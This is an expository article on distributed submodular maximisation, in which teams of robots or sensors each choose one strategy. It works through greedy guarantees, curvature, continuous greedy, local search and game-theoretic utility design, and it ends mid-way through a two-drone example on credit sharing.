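# Distributed submodular maximisation when each agent picks one strategy

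## One choice per agent and one shared objective

In distributed submodular maximisation, a team of agents, usually robots or sensors, tries to maximise one shared objective. Each agent picks exactly one option from its own finite list and may not know all of the other agents' choices. The value of each choice depends on what the others choose, and the objective has diminishing returns, so a second camera pointed at a doorway adds less than the first.

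Xu and Tzoumas (2026), in *Self-Configurable Mesh-Networks for Scalable Distributed Submodular Bandit Optimization*, give a typical case. Several cameras at fixed locations can each face one of a few directions, and the objective is to cover as many targets as possible with their combined field of view. If two cameras cover the same targets, one of the views is redundant. To avoid this, the cameras have to share their choices over radios that are slow, have limited range and can serve only a few partners at a time.

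### The problem

Number the agents 1 to n. Agent i has a finite strategy set Xᵢ, and X is the set of all agents' strategies. (Many papers call strategies "actions".) The shared objective f gives a non-negative value f(S) for every set S of strategies from X, including sets in which some agents have not chosen yet. Each agent i picks one strategy xᵢ from Xᵢ, and the agents' shared goal is to make f({x₁, …, xₙ}) as large as possible. Gharesifard and Smith (2017) studied this problem in *Distributed Submodular Maximization with Limited Information*, with the added difficulty that each agent knows only some of the choices made before its own.

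A strategy can be much more complex than a camera angle. In the drone simulations in *Communication- and Computation-Efficient Distributed Submodular Optimization in Robot Mesh Networks* (Xu, Garimella and Tzoumas, 2024), a strategy is a trajectory, and f counts the road pixels that the whole team's cameras capture along the way. *Submodular Maximization Subject to Uniform and Partition Matroids* (Kia, 2024) describes patrol problems where a strategy is an entire tour, including which places to visit, in what order and at what times.

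Papers differ in what they assume an agent knows about f. Rezazadeh and Kia (2021), in *Distributed Strategy Selection*, assume that only agent i knows Xᵢ, and that agents access f through a black box that takes a set of strategies and returns its value. Gharesifard and Smith assume less. Their agents don't need an explicit formula for f, as long as each can compute how much its own strategies would add to the choices it knows about. Xu and Tzoumas assume even less, since their cameras cannot tell how many targets lie in a direction until they have looked there.

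A separate line of work with nearly the same name splits a large dataset across machines. Each machine selects from its share, and a central node collects the selections for a final round. This is often done in MapReduce, a framework for parallel computing. In the problem here, the physical situation determines the split. Each agent has its own strategy set, picks one strategy from it to carry out, and may have no central node to report to.

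### Diminishing returns

Let A be a set of strategies that some agents have already chosen, and let x be a further strategy. The marginal gain of x given A is f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A), the value that x adds to A. Suppose f measures the floor area that a set of cameras covers, and one more camera would view 100 square metres. If the cameras in A already cover 30 of these, the marginal gain is 70. Adding another camera to A that covers 20 more of them reduces the gain to 50. Further additions to A can reduce the gain to zero but cannot increase it.

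The function f is submodular if this pattern holds throughout, that is, if for all sets A ⊆ B and every strategy x outside B

f(A ∪ {x}) − f(A) ≥ f(B ∪ {x}) − f(B).

An equivalent condition is f(A) + f(B) ≥ f(A ∪ B) + f(A ∩ B) for all A and B. In the camera example, f(A) + f(B) counts twice the floor area that both groups cover, while f(A ∪ B) counts it once. The inequality holds because this shared area is at least as large as f(A ∩ B), the area covered by the cameras that belong to both groups.

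Work in this area almost always assumes that f is monotone and normalised as well as submodular. Monotone means that adding a strategy to the set never lowers f, so an extra camera cannot do harm. Normalised means that f is zero for the empty set. This matters because the guarantees below are fractions of the best possible value, and without normalisation one could inflate any such fraction by adding a large constant to f.

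Coverage is the easiest objective to picture, but there are others. In one from *The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization* (Grimsman, Ali and colleagues, 2018), agents attack or serve targets and may fail. Target t has value vₜ, agent i succeeds with probability pᵢ, and each target contributes vₜ times the probability that at least one agent assigned to it succeeds. If a target has value 4 and each agent succeeds half the time, the first agent assigned to it adds 2, the second 1 and the third 0.5. For tracking and mapping, f is often a measure of information such as mutual information, and the overlap is the information that two sensors would both provide.

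If strategies never overlap, f is the sum of their separate values, so each agent can choose its own best strategy without communicating, and the result is optimal. Xu and colleagues point out that many fast methods for multi-robot exploration assume roughly this, because the robots spread out and collect unrelated information. This assumption fails when robots work close together. Curvature, a number from 0 to 1 that appears in many of the guarantees, measures how far f is from the case without overlap.

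The rule of one choice per agent is called a partition matroid, in which a set S is allowed if |S ∩ Xᵢ| ≤ 1 for every agent i. (The general version lets agent i take up to some fixed number of strategies.) A matroid is a non-empty family of allowed sets with two properties. First, removing elements from an allowed set leaves an allowed set. Second, if S and R are both allowed and S is larger, then some element of S can be added to R to form another allowed set. Here, that element can be the strategy of any agent that has chosen in S but not in R. A team can therefore build its joint choice one strategy at a time, and its earlier choices never prevent the remaining agents from choosing. The matroid allows at most one strategy per agent, while the problem requires exactly one, but this difference doesn't matter when f is monotone because giving an idle agent a strategy never lowers f.

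A partition requires disjoint strategy sets, but two agents may well share a target. Gharesifard and Smith therefore give each agent its own copy of the shared option. "Agent 1 serves the target" and "agent 2 serves the target" become different strategies, but the target still contributes to f only once. They prove that the copied problem has the same optimal value as the original and that the greedy algorithm gives the same result for both.

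### Why the guarantees are fractions

Ten agents with ten strategies each have ten billion joint choices, and every further agent multiplies the number by ten. A fast algorithm for finding the best joint choice is unlikely to exist, because the problem includes MAX k-COVER, the problem of finding k sets in a given collection whose union is as large as possible. If k agents each pick one set from the same collection and the objective is the size of the union, their best joint choice is a best cover. MAX k-COVER is NP-hard, so an algorithm that solved every team problem exactly in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the size of the input) would prove P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Minimising a submodular function without such constraints, however, takes only polynomial time.

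Researchers therefore settle for an approximation guarantee. An algorithm has guarantee α if it reaches a value of at least α · OPT, where OPT is the best possible value, for any strategy sets and any objective f that meets the stated conditions. Kia calls α the "optimality gap", which can mislead, since a larger α is better. The guarantee describes the worst instance, so an algorithm with a guarantee of one half may do far better on ordinary ones. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e, about 63 per cent, for MAX k-COVER. By the copying argument, the same limit applies to teams of agents.

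### Four agents and five targets

Grimsman and colleagues use an instance small enough to solve by hand. Targets t1 to t5 are worth 2, 1, 4, 2 and 1. Agent 1 can serve t1 or t3, agent 2 can serve t2 or t3, agent 3 can serve t3 or t4, and agent 4 can serve t4 or t5. The objective is the total value of the targets that at least one agent serves, so a second agent on the same target adds nothing.

The best total is 9, with agent 1 on t1, agent 2 on t3, agent 3 on t4 and agent 4 on t5. No assignment can do better, because the five targets total 10, four agents must leave out at least one, and the least valuable target is worth 1.

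Now let the agents choose in turn, each taking the strategy with the largest marginal gain given all the earlier choices. This is sequential greedy. Agent 1 prefers t3, worth 4, to t1, worth 2. Agent 2 sees that t3 would add nothing and takes t2. Agent 3 takes t4 for the same reason, and agent 4 takes t5. The total is 8. The missing unit is the price of agent 1's commitment to t3 without regard to what agent 2 could have done with it. (Had agent 2 gone first, the same rule would have reached 9.)

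In the final case, the agents have limited information. Agent 2 sees nobody, agent 3 sees agents 1 and 2, and agent 4 sees only agent 1. Under the local greedy rule, each agent still maximises its marginal gain, but only relative to the choices it knows. Agent 1 takes t3 as before. Agent 2 cannot see this and also takes t3. Agent 3 sees that t3 is taken, so it chooses t4. Agent 4 does not see agent 3's choice and also takes t4, since it is worth more than t5. The team ends up with t3 and t4, for a total of 6.

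| How the agents choose | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best joint choice | t1 | t3 | t4 | t5 | 9 |
| In turn, seeing every earlier choice | t3 | t2 | t4 | t5 | 8 |
| In turn, with restricted sight | t3 | t3 | t4 | t4 | 6 |

Each agent in the last row made the best choice given the earlier choices it could see. Agent 2 expected to add 4 and agent 4 expected to add 2, but both added nothing. Gharesifard and Smith stress that the value of the team's choice is the sum of the marginal gains measured against all earlier choices, while an agent with restricted sight maximises a gain measured against only some of them. The two gains differ by the agent's overlap with the choices it can't see.

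Agent 4 also cannot see agent 2's choice, but this does not lower the total because the two have no target in common. Telling agent 2 about agent 1's choice would raise the total to 7, as would telling agent 4 about agent 3's. Doing both would restore it to 8.

In this instance, the restricted team reaches 6/9, or two thirds, of the best value. The approximation guarantee for a pattern of sight is the lowest such ratio over all objectives and strategy sets, so this instance shows only that the guarantee for this pattern is at most two thirds.

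### Who can talk and who knows

The communication graph has a link from one agent to another if the first can send messages directly to the second. The information graph has an arrow from agent j to agent i if i knows j's choice when i decides. In the restricted example, the information graph's arrows run from 1 to 3, from 2 to 3 and from 1 to 4. Arrows always point from an earlier agent to a later one, so the information graph has no cycles.

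The order of play matters only through these arrows, so agents 1 and 2 in the restricted example could choose at the same time. Gharesifard and Smith also consider agents that all revise their choices simultaneously and repeatedly, each responding to the latest choices it can see. After k iterations, agent k's strategy stops changing and is the one it would have picked if the agents had chosen in turn.

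The two graphs can differ because agents can relay what they hear. Suppose the four agents stand in order on a line and each can reach only its immediate neighbours. If every agent passes on all it has heard, the information graph is complete and the total is 8. If each agent sends only its own choice over the same radios, the information graph is no longer complete. Agent 3 then knows that agent 2 took t2 but not that t3 is already taken, so it takes t3 again. Agent 4 takes t4, and the total is 7.

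Kia notes that the shortest way to relay a growing message through the team is a route that visits every agent exactly once, known as a Hamiltonian path, and that finding one is itself NP-hard. Some networks have no such path. In a star, where the outer agents can reach only the hub, a message between two outer agents must go through the hub each time. If the communication graph is disconnected, relaying cannot make the information graph complete.

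### What coordination costs

Giving a team more knowledge uses three resources: rounds of messages, message size, and evaluations of f. On the four-agent line, the relaying team needs no more rounds than the other team, but its last message carries three choices instead of one. On a line of n agents, it carries n − 1. An agent with m strategies also has to compare m marginal gains before it can decide, and each comparison requires evaluating f. In the road-coverage task of Xu and colleagues, an evaluation involves segmenting camera images, which takes noticeable time.

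How much this matters depends on the hardware. Xu and colleagues give radio speeds from 0.25 to 100 megabits per second, and messages in collaborative mapping can grow to a few megabytes. A megabyte takes 32 seconds to send at the lowest speed and less than a tenth of a second at the highest. By their rough calculation, 100 robots need about 17 minutes for one joint decision if each step of communication and computation takes a millisecond and the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of robots. If the number of steps grew in proportion to the number of robots, the decision would take a tenth of a second.

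An algorithm can use less of one resource by using more of another, or by accepting a weaker guarantee. When bandwidth is the tight constraint, the result also depends on which other agents each agent listens to. Xu and Tzoumas illustrate this with four cameras, three of which have already fixed their views. The fourth has three views to choose from, and its best choice depends on all three other cameras, but it can listen to only two of them at a time. Of the three possible pairs, one leads it to the view with the best coverage.

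## 1978 to 2014: what greedy choice and central computation can guarantee

Suppose agents can communicate without limit, so each knows all earlier choices. In 1978 George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher showed that how far greedy choice can still fall short of OPT depends on the constraint, as Vondrák recounts in *Submodularity and Curvature* (2010). If the only constraint is a limit on the solution's size, greedy choice reaches at least 1 − 1/e of OPT, about 63 per cent. Under a matroid constraint, which covers the case of one strategy per agent, it guarantees only one half. Algorithms that close this gap took about thirty years to find, and they need far more computation than agents choosing in turn.

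### Why a size limit is easier

Under a size limit of k, greedy picks k elements from one common pool, each time taking the element with the largest marginal gain. Let A be the set chosen so far, and f(A) its value. Adding all k elements of the best solution to A would raise the value to at least OPT, the value of that solution. By submodularity, the separate gains of these elements sum to at least OPT − f(A), so at least one of them gains at least 1/k of this gap. Greedy takes the best element in the whole pool, so each step closes at least 1/k of the gap.

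After k steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ · OPT. Greedy choice therefore guarantees at least 75 per cent of OPT for k = 2 and 65 per cent for k = 10, and the guaranteed fraction approaches 1 − 1/e as k grows.

The argument fails for teams because the element with the large gain may belong to an agent that has already chosen. It still holds if all agents have the same options, because each agent then picks from effectively the whole pool. In that case, sequential greedy keeps the better guarantee.

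### One half, in any order

Gharesifard and Smith trace the guarantee for agents choosing in turn to a theorem on "local greedy" algorithms from 1978, whose original proof uses linear programming. A shorter proof needs only the definitions. Let xᵢ be the strategy that agent i picks and oᵢ its strategy in a best joint choice O. Write Aᵢ for {x₁, …, xᵢ}, with A₀ empty, and A for the team's full choice. Then

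OPT ≤ f(A ∪ O)

≤ f(A) + Σᵢ [f(Aᵢ₋₁ ∪ {oᵢ}) − f(Aᵢ₋₁)]

≤ f(A) + Σᵢ [f(Aᵢ₋₁ ∪ {xᵢ}) − f(Aᵢ₋₁)]

= 2 f(A).

The first line holds because f is monotone. For the second, we add the optimal strategies to A one at a time. By submodularity, oᵢ adds no more to this enlarged set than it would have added to Aᵢ₋₁, the choices agent i saw. The third line follows from the greedy rule, since agent i could have picked oᵢ but found xᵢ at least as good. The last sum adds up the increases in f from the empty set to A, so it telescopes to f(A).

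The proof doesn't depend on how the agents are numbered, so any order gives the same guarantee. The team can use whichever order is easiest to communicate over its radios, or decide the order as it goes. The value it reaches may still vary with the order, as it did in the example with four agents and five targets.

An example with two cameras shows that no better guarantee is possible. Camera 1 can view either an area of 101 square metres or a separate area of 100 square metres. Camera 2 can view only 100 square metres of the larger area. If camera 1 chooses first, it takes the larger area, and camera 2 adds nothing. The total is 101, while the best possible total is 200. Replacing 101 with a number closer to 100 brings the ratio arbitrarily close to one half.

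If camera 2 goes first, the team reaches 200. The classical form of greedy compares all the agents' offers and lets the agent with the largest gain go next, so here it also starts with camera 1's larger area and ends at 101.

### Curvature

In the camera example, one agent's choice makes another's entirely redundant. In 1984 Michele Conforti and Gérard Cornuéjols introduced curvature to measure how far this can go. Sviridenko, Vondrák and Ward (2017), in *Optimal approximation for submodular and supermodular optimization with bounded curvature*, write the total curvature as

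c = 1 − min [f(X) − f(X \ {x})] / f({x}),

where the minimum runs over all strategies x that have some value alone. The numerator is the gain from x when every other strategy is already in the set, which is the least that x can ever add. The denominator is the value of x alone. If every camera view keeps at least half its area to itself whatever the other views cover, c is at most 0.5.

Conforti and Cornuéjols proved that greedy reaches at least 1/(1 + c) of OPT under a matroid constraint. This is 100 per cent at c = 0, 67 per cent at c = 0.5 and 50 per cent at c = 1. A small change to the proof above gives the same bound for agents choosing in turn. Its first line uses only the fact that adding A to O does no harm. With curvature c, adding A to O raises the value by at least (1 − c) f(A), so

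OPT + (1 − c) f(A) ≤ f(A ∪ O) ≤ 2 f(A),

and therefore f(A) ≥ OPT/(1 + c). (If some agents' greedy and optimal strategies coincide, the proof needs a little more bookkeeping, but the bound is the same.)

Total curvature is a weak measure because a single strategy can determine it. In the example with five targets, three agents each have a strategy that serves t3. Any one of these strategies adds nothing once the other two are in the set, so c = 1 and the bound is one half, although sequential greedy reached 8 out of 9. Total curvature also includes overlap between two strategies of the same agent, even though the agent can never use both.

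### The ceiling at 63 per cent

The limit of 1 − 1/e has two justifications. The first concerns algorithms that can only evaluate f on particular sets. In *Best Algorithms for Approximating the Maximum of a Submodular Set Function*, Nemhauser and Wolsey (1978) studied a family of algorithms that choose K elements from a pool of N by trying every set of q starting elements and completing each one greedily. This takes on the order of N^(q+1) computations, and they proved that no algorithm with that much computation can guarantee more. For K = 10, plain greedy guarantees 65 per cent, trying every first element guarantees 69 per cent, and trying every first pair guarantees about 73 per cent. Each improvement multiplies the computation by N. For any fixed q, the guarantee falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, as K grows.

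Vondrák describes an instance that shows where the number comes from. Divide the elements into k hidden blocks of equal size, and let the solution contain as many elements as one block. The objective is

f(S) = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)⋯(1 − sₖ),

where sᵢ is the fraction of block i that S contains. One complete block has value 1. The same number of elements spread evenly over all the blocks has value 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ, which approaches 1 − 1/e for many blocks.

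An algorithm that is not given the blocks almost always queries sets that contain nearly equal shares of each block. Altering f slightly makes its value on such sets depend only on their size, so the queries give no information about the blocks. Unless the algorithm makes exponentially many queries, it will almost certainly return a set spread evenly across the blocks.

This argument does not apply to an algorithm that can read the formula for f. Uriel Feige's 1998 limit for MAX k-COVER, mentioned earlier, covers that case, because the input there lists every set in full. Feige's limit assumes P ≠ NP, but the limit on queries does not. Both limit computation, so they would apply even to a team with perfect communication. A small team can avoid them by trying every joint choice.

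### Continuous greedy

Sequential greedy loses value because each agent commits fully before later agents choose. Continuous greedy, which Gruia Călinescu, Chandra Chekuri, Martin Pál and Jan Vondrák published in full in 2011, lets all agents commit gradually. It gives each strategy x a probability yₓ, and the probabilities of each agent's strategies sum to at most 1.

The algorithm replaces f with its multilinear extension F. Let R be a random set that includes each strategy x independently with probability yₓ. Then F(y) is the expected value of f(R):

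F(y) = Σ f(R) · ∏ yₓ · ∏ (1 − yₓ),

where the sum runs over all sets R of strategies, the first product over the strategies in R and the second over those outside it. When all the probabilities are 0 or 1, as Kia notes, F agrees with f. The derivative of F with respect to yₓ is the expected marginal gain of x,

ωₓ = E[f(R ∪ {x}) − f(R \ {x})].

For a team with one strategy per agent, the algorithm works as follows.

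1. Set every probability to zero.
2. Draw many random sets R from the current probabilities and use them to estimate ωₓ for every strategy.
3. For each agent, raise the probability of the strategy with the largest ωₓ by a small amount δ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each agent's probabilities sum to 1.
5. Round the probabilities to one strategy per agent.

The guarantee follows from one inequality. At any point y, the expected gains ωₓ of the optimal strategies sum to at least OPT − F(y), for the same reason as in the proof for a size limit. Each agent moves towards its own best strategy, so the team gains at least as much as it would by moving towards the optimal ones. If time t runs from 0 to 1 while the probabilities grow, then

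dF/dt ≥ OPT − F.

The gap to OPT therefore shrinks at least as fast as e^(−t) and is at most OPT/e at t = 1. Under a size limit, greedy closes a fraction of the gap at every step because it can pick from the whole pool. Continuous greedy does the same for a team because every agent has some probability left to assign until t = 1.

In the two-camera example, camera 1 first adds probability to its larger area, which has a gain of 101, compared with 100 for its other area. Meanwhile, camera 2 adds probability to its only view. Once camera 2's probability passes 0.01, the expected gain of camera 1's larger area falls below 100, so camera 1 puts its remaining 0.99 on the other area. With very small steps, F ends at about 199 out of 200, whereas sequential greedy stopped at 101.

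F allows a random set to contain two strategies of the same agent, or none. Rounding instead has each agent draw exactly one strategy according to its probabilities. This cannot lower the expected value, because an agent's strategies together never add more than the sum of their separate gains.

Pipage rounding achieves the same without a random draw. It shifts probability between two of an agent's strategies until one reaches zero. F is convex along this shift because the two strategies have diminishing returns with respect to each other, so F is at least as high at one end or the other as at the starting point. Repeating this leaves every agent with one strategy. In the example, pipage rounding moves camera 1's last 0.01 to the smaller area and reaches 200.

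Computing F exactly requires evaluating f on every subset of X, so the algorithm relies on sampling instead. Vondrák's analysis uses a step size of 1/|X|², where |X| is the total number of strategies. For 100 agents with ten strategies each, that means a million steps, each with a thousand expected gains to estimate. Sequential greedy needs only a thousand marginal gains in total. Ene and Nguyễn (2017) reduced the number of evaluations to nearly linear in |X| for partition matroids, but they call their algorithms "impractical but theoretically interesting".

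Continuous greedy in this form also needs a central computer, because every ωₓ depends on the probabilities of the whole team. From 2019, researchers developed versions in which the agents exchange their probabilities over a network.

### Searching with a different objective

Another way to guarantee more than half of OPT keeps a definite strategy for each agent throughout. Ordinary local search starts from any joint choice and lets one agent at a time switch strategy if this raises f. It can get stuck near half of OPT. Suppose two halls have 100 square metres each. Camera 1 can view the whole west hall or 51 square metres of the east hall, and camera 2 can view the whole east hall or 51 square metres of the west hall. If both start with the smaller view, they cover 102 square metres. If camera 1 alone switches to the west hall, its new view includes everything camera 2 already sees, and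 the total drops to 100. The same happens if camera 2 alone switches, so the search stops at 102 square metres, although the cameras could cover all 200.

Filmus and Ward (2012), in *Monotone Submodular Maximization over a Matroid via Non-Oblivious Local Search*, make the same kind of switches but judge them by an auxiliary function g, which favours joint choices that keep their value when some strategies drop out. Adding a strategy x increases g by the average marginal gain of x over random subsets of the strategies already in the set. To form each subset, they draw a number p between 0 and 1 with density eᵖ/(e − 1) and keep each strategy with probability p.

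For coverage, g counts the second covering of an area about 0.42 times as much as the first. In the two halls, camera 1's switch lowers f from 102 to 100 but raises g from 102 to about 121, because 51 square metres are now covered twice. Camera 2 can then take the east hall, which raises f to 200. Filmus and Ward prove that if no single switch can improve a joint choice under g, that choice has at least 1 − 1/e of the optimal value.

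Their method needs no rounding, but it also relies on sampling, because computing g exactly takes exponentially many evaluations of f. The running time for a guarantee of 1 − 1/e − ε grows roughly as n⁴|X|/ε³.

An algorithm that adjusts probabilities can get stuck in the same way. In the two halls, once each camera puts all its probability on its smaller view, ωₓ is 51 for that view and 49 for the larger one, so an algorithm that only follows the gradient of F will stay there. Continuous greedy avoids this by starting from zero, where the larger views gain 100. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Near-Optimal Online Learning for Multi-Agent Submodular Coordination* that stationary points of F are guaranteed to reach only 1/(1 + c) of the maximum.

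Their remedy follows Filmus and Ward. They average the gradient over points zy, which scale every agent's commitment by a factor z between 0 and 1, and weight each point by e^(c(z−1)). At the stuck point in the two halls, with c = 1, this average is about 44 for each larger view and 32 for each smaller one, so both cameras move away from that point. Every stationary point of the new objective achieves at least (1 − e^(−c))/c of the optimal value.

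### Two curvature ratios that papers call tight

Vondrák derived the ratio (1 − e^(−c))/c by analysing continuous greedy. With curvature c, the inequality above improves to dF/dt ≥ OPT − cF, and solving it up to t = 1 gives this ratio. Vondrák also proved that no algorithm with a polynomial number of queries can guarantee more. Sviridenko and colleagues nevertheless guarantee almost 1 − c/e, which is larger for every c strictly between 0 and 1, and they prove that their ratio is also the best possible.

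Both results are correct because they use different definitions of curvature. Vondrák's limit uses curvature with respect to the optimum, which is the smallest c such that adding any set T to a best solution O still gains at least (1 − c) f(T). If T and O share strategies, the gain also includes each shared strategy's marginal gain given all the others. A function with total curvature c has curvature at most c in this sense, but the converse is false.

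The two kinds of curvature differ on the hidden blocks. If the solution is limited to a fraction c of one block's size, the best solution has value c and an evenly spread one has about 1 − e^(−c), which gives Vondrák's ratio. The curvature with respect to the optimum is c, but the total curvature is 1 because an element adds nothing once another block is complete. A bound on total curvature below 1 rules out this instance, which leaves room for a better guarantee.

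To reach it, Sviridenko and colleagues split the objective into f = g + ℓ (this g is unrelated to the auxiliary function above). For a set A of strategies, ℓ(A) adds up the gain of each strategy when all the others in X are present. This is the part of the value that no overlap can remove, and it amounts to at least (1 − c) f(A). Their modified continuous greedy guesses ℓ(O) and restricts each step to directions that gain at least this much in ℓ. Up to a small error, it finds a joint choice S with

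f(S) ≥ (1 − 1/e) g(O) + ℓ(O) = (1 − 1/e) f(O) + ℓ(O)/e ≥ (1 − c/e) f(O).

The loss of 1/e therefore applies only to the part of the value that overlap can affect.

| Guarantee | Kind of curvature | c = 0 | c = 0.5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential greedy, 1/(1 + c) | Total | 100% | 66.7% | 50% |
| Continuous greedy, (1 − e^(−c))/c | With respect to the optimum | 100% | 78.7% | 63.2% |
| Sviridenko and colleagues, 1 − c/e | Total | 100% | 81.6% | 63.2% |

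Zhang and colleagues define total curvature and then call (1 − e^(−c))/c the tight ratio. Their guarantee holds, but under that definition the best possible ratio is 1 − c/e. At c = 0.5 the two ratios differ by about three percentage points, much less than the twelve points between sequential greedy and Vondrák's ratio. Computing total curvature takes only f(X) and two further evaluations per strategy, while computing curvature with respect to the optimum generally requires knowing an optimal solution.

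### Removing the randomness

Continuous greedy and the search of Filmus and Ward both rely on random samples. *Deterministic (1/2 + ε)-Approximation for Submodular Maximization over a Matroid* (Buchbinder, Feldman and Garg, 2018) gave the first deterministic algorithm to improve on sequential greedy's guarantee of one half, reaching 0.5008. *Deterministic Algorithm and Faster Algorithm for Submodular Maximization subject to a Matroid* (Buchbinder and Feldman, 2024) raised this to 1 − 1/e − ε for any ε > 0. Randomness therefore improves the guarantee by at most an arbitrarily small ε.

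Their algorithm is a non-oblivious local search with a much simpler auxiliary function. The algorithm divides the team's current strategies into L groups, and the auxiliary function is a weighted sum of f over every combination of groups. As in Filmus and Ward's search, a joint choice scores well if it keeps its value when parts of it are missing, but there are now only 2ᴸ combinations. Each step either moves a strategy to another group or replaces it with a different strategy.

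The idealised search repeats such steps until none of them helps, and with L groups it guarantees 1 − (1 + 1/L)^(−L). With one group it is ordinary local search, which guarantees one half. Two groups give 56 per cent, five give 60 per cent and ten give 61 per cent. The idealised search may take exponentially long, so Buchbinder and Feldman stop at an approximate local optimum, which lowers the guarantee a little further.

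For n agents, the number of queries grows roughly with n|X|, apart from logarithmic factors and factors that depend on ε. A randomised version needs roughly |X| + n√|X| queries. The dependence on ε is steep because each extra group doubles the number of evaluations of f needed to compute one value of the auxiliary function. With ten groups, each value requires 1,024 evaluations. For 100 agents with ten strategies each, n|X| is 100,000, so ten groups would require about 100 million evaluations, even without the remaining factors.

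## 2002 to 2020: agents as players in a game

When agents choose once each, in turn, the early ones commit without knowing what the later ones can do. Letting them reconsider is a simple improvement. In the two-camera example, sequential greedy stopped at 101 square metres out of 200. If camera 1 chooses again while camera 2 keeps its view, the larger area adds only 1 square metre and the smaller one adds 100. Camera 1 switches, and the team covers all 200.

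Game theory has tools for analysing where such revision ends. Each agent i tries to maximise a utility Uᵢ, a number that depends on the whole team's choice. A strategy that maximises Uᵢ given the others' current choices is a best response. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's strategy is a best response, so no agent can gain by switching alone. The agents need not be selfish in the ordinary sense, because a designer chooses their utilities and can pick ones whose equilibria have a high value of f.

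A game may have several equilibria. The price of anarchy is the value of f at the worst equilibrium divided by OPT, and for a family of games it is the lowest such ratio in the family. Despite the name, a higher price of anarchy is better. It is an approximation guarantee for any procedure that ends at an equilibrium.

### Valid utility games

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, found conditions under which every equilibrium is worth at least half of OPT. The applications were facility location, traffic routing and auctions, where the players may be real competitors. Let A be the team's joint choice and A₋ᵢ the choices of everyone except agent i. A game with a monotone submodular objective f is a valid utility game if, for every A,

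- each agent's utility is at least its marginal gain, Uᵢ(A) ≥ f(A) − f(A₋ᵢ), and
- the utilities sum to at most f(A).

The proof resembles the one for sequential greedy. Let A be an equilibrium, and let O be a best joint choice, in which agent i picks oᵢ. Then

OPT ≤ f(A ∪ O)

≤ f(A) + Σᵢ [f(A₋ᵢ ∪ {oᵢ}) − f(A₋ᵢ)]

≤ f(A) + Σᵢ Uᵢ(oᵢ, A₋ᵢ)

≤ f(A) + Σᵢ Uᵢ(A)

≤ 2 f(A).

The first two lines use monotonicity and submodularity, as before. The third uses the first condition, applied to the joint choice in which agent i has switched to oᵢ. The fourth holds because A is an equilibrium, so no agent i gains by switching to oᵢ. The last uses the second condition.

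The bound is tight. In the two-hall example, the joint choice where ordinary local search got stuck is an equilibrium worth 102 out of 200.

The proof uses the equilibrium only in the fourth line, to compare what agent i gets from its current strategy with what it would get from oᵢ. The proof therefore also covers agents that never reach an equilibrium, as long as each agent i does about as well on average as it would have done by always playing oᵢ. The average value of f is then at least about half of OPT.

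### When revision stops

Vetta's theorem applies to equilibria but doesn't guarantee that the agents reach one. The simplest way to ensure that they do is to set each agent's utility equal to its marginal gain, Uᵢ(A) = f(A) − f(A₋ᵢ). The first condition then holds with equality. The second holds because an agent's gain given all the others is at most its gain given only the agents numbered before it, and the latter gains sum to f(A).

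When agent i switches strategy, f(A₋ᵢ) stays the same, so Uᵢ changes by exactly as much as f does. A game is called a potential game if a single function changes by the same amount as an agent's utility whenever any one agent switches. If agents switch one at a time, and only when they gain, each switch raises f, so the team never returns to an earlier joint choice. There are finitely many joint choices, so the switching must stop, and it can only stop at an equilibrium.

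In the example with four agents and five targets, restricted sight left agents 1 and 2 both on t3 and agents 3 and 4 both on t4, for a total of 6. If they can now see one another and revise their choices in order, agent 1 moves to t1, agents 2 and 3 stay, and agent 4 moves to t5. The total is then 9, the best possible. If agent 2 had revised first, it would have moved to t2 and the team would have stopped at 8.

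Other utilities can satisfy Vetta's conditions without creating a potential game, in which case best responses may cycle for ever. Goemans, Mirrokni and Vetta (2005), in *Sink Equilibria and Convergence*, studied sink equilibria, which are sets of joint choices that best-response play cannot leave once it enters. Sink equilibria always exist, even in games without a Nash equilibrium of the kind defined above. Goemans and colleagues give a valid utility game in which play settles at a value far below what one would expect from the price of anarchy. *Quality of Non-Convergent Best Response Processes in Multi-Agent Systems through Sink Equilibrium* (2024) derives guarantees for sink equilibria and notes that they arise naturally when the agents' utilities are not perfectly aligned.

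Even in a potential game, revision can take exponentially many steps. This is known for congestion games, in which an agent's utility depends only on which resources it uses and how many others use each one. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, point out that finding an equilibrium of a congestion game is PLS-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in a large class of local search problems for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm.

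A better bound on convergence time holds when each agent picks a single resource, or more generally when its options are the largest allowed sets of a matroid. Paccagnan and Marden (2018), in the second part of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, cite a bound of n²m times the matroid's rank on the number of rounds, with every agent revising once per round. Here n is the number of agents, m is the number of resources, and the rank is the number of resources in each option. Paccagnan and Marden also simulated a mobile network of 100 storage nodes, each of which could hold five of 1,000 data items. The bound for this network is 50 million rounds, but in 100,000 random instances the nodes needed between five and six rounds on average and never more than eleven.

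With marginal-gain utilities, agents that start with no strategies achieve at least half of OPT after one round, even if they haven't reached an equilibrium, because that round is sequential greedy. Later revisions never lower f. Running time matters more for utilities with a better price of anarchy, because f may fall while the agents are revising their strategies and the guarantee holds only once they stop.

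### Dividing the credit for a target

In a covering problem, each agent picks one target, and f is the total value of the targets that at least one agent picks. A credit rule sets the share s(j) of a target's value that each agent receives when j agents pick it. With marginal-gain utilities, s(1) = 1 and s(j) = 0 for every larger j, because a target picked by several agents stays covered if any one of them leaves. Equal sharing gives each agent 1/j.

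In 2009 Martin Gairing found a rule for assigning credit that raises the value of the worst equilibrium to 1 − 1/e of OPT, the limit for polynomial-time algorithms. An agent alone on a target receives credit for its full value. If two agents choose the target, each receives about 0.418 of the value; with three, each receives about 0.254, and with four, about 0.180. Two agents' shares add up to only 84 per cent of the target's value. The designer doesn't have to distribute the full value, because the credit is only a number in the agents' programs.

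An example with two drones shows why rewarding duplication can help. Drone 1 can take the left or the middle target, and drone 2 can take the middle or the right one. The left target is worth 9, the middle 10 and the right 1. The best total is 19, with drone 1 on the left and drone 2 in the middle.

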